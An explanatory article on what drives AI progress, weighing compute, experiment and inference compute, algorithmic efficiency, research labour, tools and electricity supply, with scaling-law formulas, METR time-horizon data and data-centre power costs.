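# Whether AI progress depends on tools and people as well as compute and energy

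## How AI progress is measured and what goes into it

Artificial intelligence (AI) advances when new systems do things that earlier systems could not, or do the same things more cheaply. The inputs to this progress include computing power ("compute"), the energy that runs it, algorithms, data, researchers, and the tools and shared knowledge that people and machines use. Most researchers would agree that all of these matter to some degree, but they disagree about which input has driven progress so far, which is in short supply today, and whether plenty of one can make up for a lack of another.

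Forecasts of AI progress shift by years depending on what they assume drives it. OpenAI's spending plans imply that its compute will grow more slowly after about 2028. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect of such a slowdown if better algorithms came only from computer experiments. AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the existing trend implied. Other forecasters take very seriously the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research, get better at it, and speed up progress without new chips, which this model excludes by assumption. Researchers call this kind of self-sustaining acceleration a software intelligence explosion.

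Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides that feedback loop into three steps: a more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. Much of the dispute concerns the second step, because extra thinking may add little if a laboratory cannot run more experiments to test it. Davidson thinks the matter "could go either way", but expects fully automated research to make progress two to three times faster even if no explosion follows.

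### Three uses of compute

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Experiment compute is the computing power a company uses to test research ideas. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, for customers or for the company's own staff.

The final training run is the best-known use of compute, but it accounts for a small part of research spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute for research and development, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models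 that were never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculations is probably somewhat lower than their share of the spending. Inference cost OpenAI a further $1.8 billion that year, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected.

The compute used to train a model can fall while the compute used for experiments rises. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 did better at many useful tasks, such as coding. In Epoch AI's rough account, new methods for the later stages of training made $20 million of initial training as effective as $200 million. The experiments behind those methods took more compute than before, so the whole project was not necessarily cheaper. Looking only at the final training run would therefore give the false impression that compute had become less important.

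All three uses draw on the same fast-growing supply of computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and threefold at OpenAI. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been doubling every nine months.

### Software progress and effective compute

Improvements in algorithms and data have no natural unit, so researchers measure them by the compute they save. Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. If a new training method reaches last year's capability with a third of the compute, software efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this efficiency gain, which is the amount a developer with the old software would have needed for the same result. The rate of software progress is poorly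 known. One guess, from an Epoch AI newsletter essay, is that efficiency rises about tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50.

The definition is convenient but handles some cases poorly. It assumes that an improvement raises efficiency by the same factor at every model size, yet the benefit of some improvements, called scale-dependent innovations, grows with training compute. A company that only trains larger models will then seem to have made software progress, even though nobody has invented anything new. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, is also hard to account for. It lets developers reach an existing level of capability with far less compute but does not by itself improve the best models, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model.

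### Measuring capability

Software progress is the reduction in compute needed to reach a given capability, so estimating it requires a way to measure capability. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) work poorly for this because good models soon score near 100%, and their scores no longer show which is better. Two measures that cover longer periods recur throughout the debate.

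The Epoch Capabilities Index merges 41 benchmarks into one score. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits them all at once so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope measures how sharply scores change around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not "15% more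 capable" than one at 130.

The index is fitted to benchmark scores alone, with no assumptions about compute or release dates, so researchers can compare it with compute without having assumed a link between the two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the scores to estimate the pace of algorithmic improvement and to look for sudden accelerations.

A single number hides differences in skill. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on the index with a record score in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. A high score also doesn't guarantee good work in an office. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the top two on the index, real tasks from Epoch's own work,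 and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

The other measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them, which is usually much less. A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent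 on the rest. The human times are based on capable newcomers to a project, who are slower than people who already know the code.

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and its growth has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

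The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran an earlier version of the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The evidence is weakest for long tasks. In the task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured human time, and METR estimated the others. The same multiple in task length can also mean different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier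 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Both measures favour tasks that a computer can check, but much research work can't be checked that way. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Forecasters who use benchmark horizons without adjustment in a model of automated research therefore probably overstate how much research labour AI supplies.

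### From growth shares to causes

Effective compute can be used to estimate each input's share of progress. Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grows by a factor of 4 each year and software efficiency by a factor of 3, so effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. Because the two factors multiply, a logarithmic scale is the sensible way to divide the credit, since it turns multiplication into addition. Compute's share is then log 4 / log 12, or about 56%, and software's is the other 44%.

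Without compute growth, progress would continue at 44% of its former pace only if software gains arrived regardless of compute, but researchers find many of those gains by running experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker make the extreme assumption that experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms. Suppose that compute growth slows from fourfold a year to twofold, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale. If software progress doesn't depend on compute, effective compute still grows sixfold a year (2 × 3). Under Whitfill and colleagues' assumption, software growth eventually halves too, to about 1.7-fold, and effective compute grows only 3.5-fold. Compute's historical share of progress is 56% in both cases. It would also be 56% if AI researchers were about to make experiments nearly unnecessary, in which case software progress might speed up even if the number of chips stopped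 growing.

People debating what drives AI progress often confuse three questions. The first is which input explains past growth, and the 56% is an answer to that. The second is which input is the bottleneck now, meaning the one whose shortage holds progress back even when the others are plentiful. Finding it means estimating how much a laboratory could gain from 10% more chips, 10% more electricity or 10% more good researchers. Energy could easily be the bottleneck today even if it explains little of past growth, because there used to be enough of it. The third is whether one input can replace another, for instance whether a hundred times more research labour could make up for a fixed stock of chips. No laboratory has ever been in that position, so past growth gives only indirect evidence about it.

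### The idea production function

Economists have a standard equation for research that keeps these questions apart. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI. With slightly simpler symbols than theirs, it reads

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ.

- A is software quality, the efficiency factor in effective compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves.
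- K is experiment compute.
- L is research labour, the thinking and engineering that people or AI systems put into research.
- F combines K and L into a single amount of research effort. Doubling both doubles F.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. When it is below 1, twice the effort at one moment gives less than twice the progress.
- φ says how past progress affects new progress. At φ = 1, constant effort improves software by the same percentage every year. Below 1, each further doubling takes more effort than the last, which is what economists mean by diminishing returns to research. Above 1, improvements get easier as they accumulate.
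- θ is a constant for overall productivity, covering whatever the other symbols leave out.

Researchers often combine φ and λ into one number, the returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ). This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Whether an explosion is possible depends heavily on r.

The equation also shows how software progress slows when compute stops growing. Suppose, for illustration, that K is the only input, that it had been growing fourfold a year, and that λ is 1. Threefold annual software growth then implies an r of log 3 / log 4, or about 0.79. Once K stops growing, software keeps improving because the existing chips go on running experiments, but it improves more slowly because each improvement is harder to find than the last. The pace falls from 3 times a year to 1.7 times after about nine months, and to 1.2 times after three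 years.

Whether labour could rescue progress in that situation depends on F. Whitfill and Wu use the form

F(K, L) = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which says how easily one input replaces the other. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).) Give the two inputs equal weight, start them at equal amounts, and then raise labour tenfold with compute constant. If σ is 2, research effort rises 4.3 times and has no ceiling. If σ is 0.5, it rises only 1.8 times, and no amount of extra labour will ever take it past 2. Below 1 the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either becomes a bottleneck; above 1 they are substitutes. The two estimates of σ that Whitfill and Wu make from the same data fall on opposite sides of 1.

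Inference compute enters the equation through research labour, L. Once an AI system can do a researcher's job, L becomes the human staff plus the number of AI copies a company can run. That number rises with both inference compute and software quality, A, so A helps determine its own growth through a feedback loop.

The equation has no term for training compute, so it does not fit scale-dependent innovations well. According to the Epoch AI essay, models of this kind may overstate what research effort alone can do. Energy has no term either; it affects progress by limiting how many chips can run. Better data counts as a higher A. Tools and shared knowledge can make each hour of L more productive or raise θ, but the equation does not distinguish between these effects.

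### Two senses of "people" and of "tools"

Someone who argues that AI progress depends on people may mean researchers, the human part of L. Researchers are hard to count. Whitfill and Wu had to use total headcounts, which include sales and product staff, and assume that the proportions stayed constant. Or the person may mean the much larger group who provide models with training data and guidance, such as experts who write worked solutions, contractors who grade answers, and users who correct an AI system halfway through a task. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on this kind of data and on the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Most people in this larger group never propose a research idea, and their work is counted in A, as better data.

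"Tools" can likewise refer to what researchers use, such as instruments and software, or to what an AI system itself uses. Biologists use AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and OpenAI's researchers use coding agents heavily. These agents are AI systems that write and run programs, and Epoch AI finds that the value of that use is doubling roughly every month. To measure a time horizon, METR runs each model in a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its work over many steps, and chooses the scaffold to suit the model. The published horizon therefore describes the model together with its tools, and a better scaffold can lengthen it without any change to the model. Coding agents fit both meanings, since they help researchers and use tools of their own.

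## The case that computing power drives AI progress

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation beat all others in the end, "and by a large margin". Sutton attributes this to the exponential fall in the cost of a calculation. Researchers usually work as if their computing power will never grow, in which case building human knowledge of chess or grammar into a program is one of the few ways to improve it. But within a few years far more computing power becomes available, and a simple method that can use it overtakes the one built on human knowledge, which can't.

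This is a claim about which research succeeds. Researchers still have to find the general methods, and the modern form of the argument depends on how those methods perform as compute grows.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made the relationship between compute and performance measurable in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected it in 2022. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reproduce the formula that Hoffmann's team fitted to language models:

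L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69.

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training text. The constant 1.69 stands for the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the penalties for too small a model and too little text. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing power can reduce one penalty only by increasing the other.

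With the best balance between model size and training data, the avoidable part of a model's loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.154. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the avoidable loss, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. Returns diminish steeply but predictably, so a company can estimate what a larger training run will achieve before paying for it.

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams disagreed about how to balance model size against training data. For a training run of 10^23 calculations, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. Hoffmann's rule gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, and reaches a lower loss. Researchers call the switch to Hoffmann's rule "Chinchilla rebalancing", after the model his team trained to demonstrate it.

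Benchmark scores have also risen with training compute, which matters because loss is not the same as usefulness. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that this trend has held for more than a decade and across several orders of magnitude of compute.

### The growth of training compute

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of notable AI models had been doubling roughly every six months, or growing fourfold a year. Companies now publish too little to show whether their largest training runs have kept up that pace. The world's total AI computing capacity is easier to track, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites a 2026 estimate that it doubles every seven months, or grows a little over threefold a year.

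Final training runs account for little of the recent progress. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Those who argue that compute drives progress therefore count all uses of chips. IAPS argues that initial training, experiments, artificial training data, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and service to customers all benefit from scale. It adds that OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. That ratio is weak evidence on its own, since a company might spend this way because chips are expensive and good researchers are hard to find.

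A better argument from the same source is that for ten years developers have spent the savings from better algorithms on larger models and more users. No company working towards advanced AI has ever had enough chips. The efficient Chinese models that DeepSeek trained under export controls didn't change this. If compute mattered less as algorithms improved, a developer that learned to train a model at half the cost would keep the money it saved.

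### Algorithmic progress that depends on compute

Better algorithms are the obvious rival explanation for AI progress. In 2024, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that algorithmic improvements between 2012 and 2023 cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. The best recent argument for the compute view is that most of this gain itself depended on compute.

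Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the source of the factor of 22,000. They replaced components of a small modern language model, with 3.6 million parameters, with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most differences were small. A newer way of encoding word order improved efficiency by 44%, a newer activation function by 17%, and newer schedules for adjusting the learning rate by less than 5%.

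The gains also overlapped. Measured separately and multiplied together, the gains from four of the newer components should have made training 3.55 times as efficient, but when the team reverted all four at once, efficiency changed by a factor of only 1.33. An old component may work worse in a modern model than it did alongside others from its own period, in which case testing components one at a time exaggerates what each contributed.

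The tested improvements, including the change from the older network design, together gave a factor of 7.9. Published estimates for improvements the team couldn't easily test give further factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these factors gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

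The team then compared algorithms over a range of sizes instead of at a single size. They trained Transformers, which were introduced in 2017 and underlie nearly all current language models, and LSTMs, the design that came before. The avoidable loss fell as a power of compute for both, with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. An LSTM therefore needs compute in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with C. The Transformer's advantage in compute grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.4.

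In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage rose from 7.9 times at 10^15 calculations to 29 times at about 3 × 10^16, which makes it a scale-dependent innovation. Most later refinements do not depend on scale in this way, since a Transformer with 2017-style components had a scaling exponent of 0.089, almost the same as that of the modern version.

Chinchilla rebalancing depends on scale too, because Kaplan's rule and Hoffmann's give similar results at around 10^20 calculations and diverge above that. Extending both trends to the largest training budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 calculations, Gundlach and colleagues arrive at this breakdown:

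| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

An earlier version of the analysis, extended to about 10^23 calculations, put the total at over 20,000. In both versions, two ideas account for most of the progress, and they became more valuable each year because companies kept training larger models.

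This makes the usual measurements of software progress hard to interpret. For example, the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63% is mostly extrapolating the growth of compute.

In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), James Tillman uses the earlier figures to estimate how much efficiency would have improved if compute had not grown. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025. With compute held at 10^18 calculations, it would have improved only 155-fold. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7, which is roughly half the pace. Nearly all of that remaining improvement comes from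 the switch to the Transformer, which a field can make only once.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments stopped short of 10^17 calculations, but the conclusion concerns models trained with more than 10^22. It therefore extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude from models that fit on eight older graphics chips, and over that range a small error in the exponents can greatly change the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Without that fixed point, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times.

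The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well and wrote little about scaling LSTMs. Better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap, but no one is likely to spend a frontier budget on an abandoned design to find out.

Other evidence suggests that the paper understates the role of scale. It treats the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought points to two studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. The studies disagree about its size. One estimated a factor of 7 at 10^22 calculations, and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20.

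Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a separate test with budgets of up to 10^19 calculations, well above the range of the LSTM experiments. They compared published training recipes from 2019 to 2025, all for Transformers, and found that six years of changes to the models had made training only 3.7 times as efficient. They don't conclude that this work was unimportant, since much of it kept very large training runs from failing, for instance by preventing numerical instability or memory shortages, and so made larger amounts of compute usable. A test on small models can't measure that benefit. Patel and Han also found that better data had contributed more than better models at this scale, which is less favorable to the view that compute drives progress.

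So the total of 3,360 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The claim that a few scale-dependent innovations produced most of the measured gain is much more reliable, because it held in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried.

### Finding ideas that work only at scale

If the best ideas show their value only in large models, a laboratory also needs a lot of compute to discover them. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes an attempt to sort past innovations by whether their benefits depend on scale. The team reviewed several families of language models and tested some of the techniques on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three techniques that help at any size together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. The Transformer, by contrast, makes training 10 to 50 times as efficient at large scale, and Josephson attributes perhaps 99%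 of the historical gain to innovations that depend on scale.

The 99% is a rough judgement. The figure of 3.5 comes from the team's own tests, and the larger figures come from the literature. The team also experimented at only one model size, so it couldn't observe how any gain changes with scale, and it classified some techniques partly by which models used them. Josephson's practical point is better supported. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A laboratory can also make the opposite mistake and discard an idea that looks mediocre in a small test but would have been excellent in a large one.

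Reinforcement learning may be an important case. A model learns from its successes, so it has to succeed sometimes for the method to work, and a very small model might never solve a hard problem. Epoch AI thinks training GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time. No one has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning varies with compute as carefully as Gundlach's team did for the Transformer, and Forethought calls the question deeply uncertain.

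Tillman's account also explains how more compute can substitute for research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. If nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would then beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, and any competent researcher would notice. In a small academic experiment, the difference might be lost among the effects of careful tuning. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Tillman and Tom Davidson apply the same concern to automated AI researchers with small experiment budgets. Even a million of them might keep finding modest improvements and missing large ones.

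Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though frontier-scale runs have become rarer. Josephson replies that an experiment on dozens or hundreds of high-end chips, which a leading laboratory now considers small, would have been vast a few years ago. Both may be right, in which case the outcome depends on how much labour can replace experiments.

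Cunningham and colleagues use a very simple model to show what a complete dependence on scale would mean. Let

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. Under these conditions even a superb automated researcher would soon get stuck.

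They also give the best objection to their own model, which is that researchers perhaps found algorithms suited to large scale because they knew larger scale was coming. A company that expects four times the compute next year has little reason to look for methods that work well in small runs. If its supply of chips stopped growing, it would have a strong reason to look for them, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The historical record can't show how many such methods exist, because the industry has never had to search hard for them. In 2019 Sutton made nearly the opposite complaint, that researchers behaved as if compute were fixed, and at least the leading companies have since stopped doing so.

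Even if algorithmic progress depends on scale, it could still be rapid on fixed hardware. Forethought notes that each increase in compute may make new kinds of algorithm feasible, so a laboratory that stopped adding chips once it had far more than laboratories have today might still have many methods left to discover.

### Whether scaling is reaching its limits

In November 2026 Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which assembles a panel of experts every five years, published a report that credits scaling with the main advances since 2021 but concludes that the approach is in trouble. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, summarises the report's two reasons: good training data that developers haven't used is becoming scarce, and the computing power behind the most advanced models is too expensive.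 The panel expects further gains to come mainly from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had expressed a similar view a year earlier, dating the age of scaling to 2020–2025 and expecting another age of research from 2026 (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

AI progress didn't slow down in 2026, and the time horizons METR measures grew faster than before. If the panel was warning that progress is levelling off, the evidence so far contradicts it.

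It makes more sense as a warning about using compute to train ever larger models on ever more text from the internet. Developers have already moved much of their effort to other methods that use compute. Giving a model more time to reason takes more inference compute, and teaching it to reason through reinforcement learning also takes a great deal. One estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite is that the change to reasoning models brought about the same benefit as a tenfold increase in initial training, but with substantially higher running costs. Part of what the panel describes as the successor to scaling is therefore another form of scaling. By the panel's own account, investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms, so expense hasn't yet stopped the build-out.

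The 2026 record still fits poorly with a strict version of the compute view. Time horizons began to double about twice as fast, while the supply of chips kept growing at roughly its earlier rate. Steady growth in compute can explain steady progress, but an acceleration needs another cause, such as better training methods or help from AI itself.

According to the compute view, AI capabilities will keep rising as long as companies keep adding chips at the present pace. Progress will slow when companies add chips more slowly, whether for lack of money, electricity or factories, even if researchers remain as inventive as before.

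## The case that energy sets the limit

Chips need electricity, so a power shortage would slow the growth of compute even if factories made plenty of chips. People who argue that energy sets the limit make a narrow claim and a broad one. The narrow claim is that electricity now limits how many AI chips can run, above all in the United States. The broad claim is that energy use drives technological progress in general, and that AI is only the latest example. The narrow claim could hold for the rest of this decade even if the broad one is false.

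### How much power AI uses

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 megawatts in Wisconsin in 2028. The data centre figures are estimates of how much power each site can draw, excluding cooling, and actual use may be lower.

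The largest site's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI also finds that the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Power therefore grows 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, because better chips do about 43% more computing per watt each year. Epoch's direct measurements of chips give nearly the same figure, 40%. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency supplies about 30% of the growth in computing capacity, and the other 70% takes more electricity.

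The world's AI compute can't keep doubling every seven months for long. AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If the doubling continued and chips' energy efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, they would need about 2,100 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts total world electricity use of 30,700 terawatt-hours a year, which averages only 3,500 gigawatts. But the build-out would also cost around $60 trillion at today's prices, so this calculation doesn't show that power would run out before money.

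The International Energy Agency (IEA) forecasts much slower growth in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. It expects the electricity use of all data centres to roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, and that of AI-focused ones to triple. Tripling in five years is about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. The agency thinks bottlenecks in energy and chip manufacturing make faster growth unlikely in the near term. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) quotes an extrapolation of 2025 trends by Epoch AI and an energy research institute, which gives 100 gigawatts for AI in 2030, also a little over three times the 2025 level. If electricity use grew 25% a year and chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, AI compute would grow about 1.75-fold a year and double every 15 months.

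### Waiting for a connection

The American grid grows slowly. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, cites an insurance broker's estimate that power to data centres has risen 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown only 2% a year. Data centres started from a small base, though, and still used only about 5% of capacity in 2025.

Works in Progress argues that the country has enough electricity and that the hard part is getting it to the data centres. Before a power plant or a very large customer can join the grid, the operator simulates power flows at peak demand to find which lines and transformers need upgrading. It handles requests in the order they arrive. If one project drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies for those behind it. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

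The connection queues overstate the backlog, because many of the projects in them will never be built. *Power is probably the forever bottleneck* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs study that found about 2,600 gigawatts of power plants and storage waiting to connect, more than twice the grid's existing capacity. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have made since 2000, and some apply for the same project in several places. Data centres wait in a separate queue, which in Texas stood at 143.5 gigawatts in October 2025, on a grid whose record demand is 85.9 gigawatts.

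Equipment is also slow to arrive. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's research institute DRI, puts the wait for a transformer at four to five years, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI build-out. It also reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of American data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation. According to Mercer's *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (2026), a data centre takes one to three years to build, but the grid works it needs can take five to 15. For reasons like these, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity.

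Some of the delays have little to do with a physical shortage of power. Goldman counted 86 projects cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them to local opposition. On November 3, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Rising electricity bills are one reason for the opposition, but a faster grid connection wouldn't satisfy people who don't want a data centre nearby.

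If power is scarcer than chips, companies should have chips they can't plug in, and if chips are scarcer, finished data centers should stand half empty. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) quotes one columnist who fears that AI companies will end up with too many chips, and another who finds it curious that chipmakers haven't raised the alarm. The IEA reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and expects it to last at least until the end of 2027. A developer with unlimited electricity would therefore still struggle to get all the chips it wanted. Power is clearly one of the limits in the United States, but the evidence that it is the tightest is weak.

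### Electricity's share of the cost

The main reply to the narrow claim is that electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost, so developers can afford to pay much more for it. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated the typical investment at $29 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. Epoch's newer estimate for New Carlisle, which Tech Jacks Solutions reported, is $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts, or $32 billion per gigawatt.

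Drawing one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. American households pay about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is a reasonable ceiling on the price, since large industrial customers usually pay closer to 8. Suppose also that the whole investment lasts five years. That is too short for the buildings but not for the chips, which make up most of the cost.

| Yearly cost of one gigawatt | At 8 cents | At 16 cents |
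|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0.7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Equipment and buildings | $6.4 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Electricity's share | 10% | 18% |

Doubling the price of electricity from 8 to 16 cents per kilowatt-hour raises the site's total annual cost by only 10%. Leaving the site idle for a year wastes $6.4 billion, about nine times the annual electricity bill at the lower price. A developer should therefore pay several times the normal price for power if the alternative is a long wait.

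xAI did roughly this in Memphis. When its data centre opened in 2024 it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines on the site. Such plants need spare capacity because a data centre's demand swings sharply and there is no grid to fall back on. The IEA estimates that developers must build 30–70% more generation than they use. If gas plants cost $2.5 billion per gigawatt, to take an illustrative price, that comes to $3.3–4.3 billion for each gigawatt of demand, or 10–13% of the cost of the data centre.

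Turbines are also scarce, which weakens this reply. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that onsite gas is necessarily faster than waiting for the grid. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) reports 47 gigawatts of onsite gas projects planned for American data centres, but builders have started work on only about a fifth of the projects, and the IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. One company can outbid another for a turbine, but together they can't buy more turbines than the factories make. So the small cost share shows that developers will pay for more power and give manufacturers a strong reason to expand, but not how soon the power will arrive.

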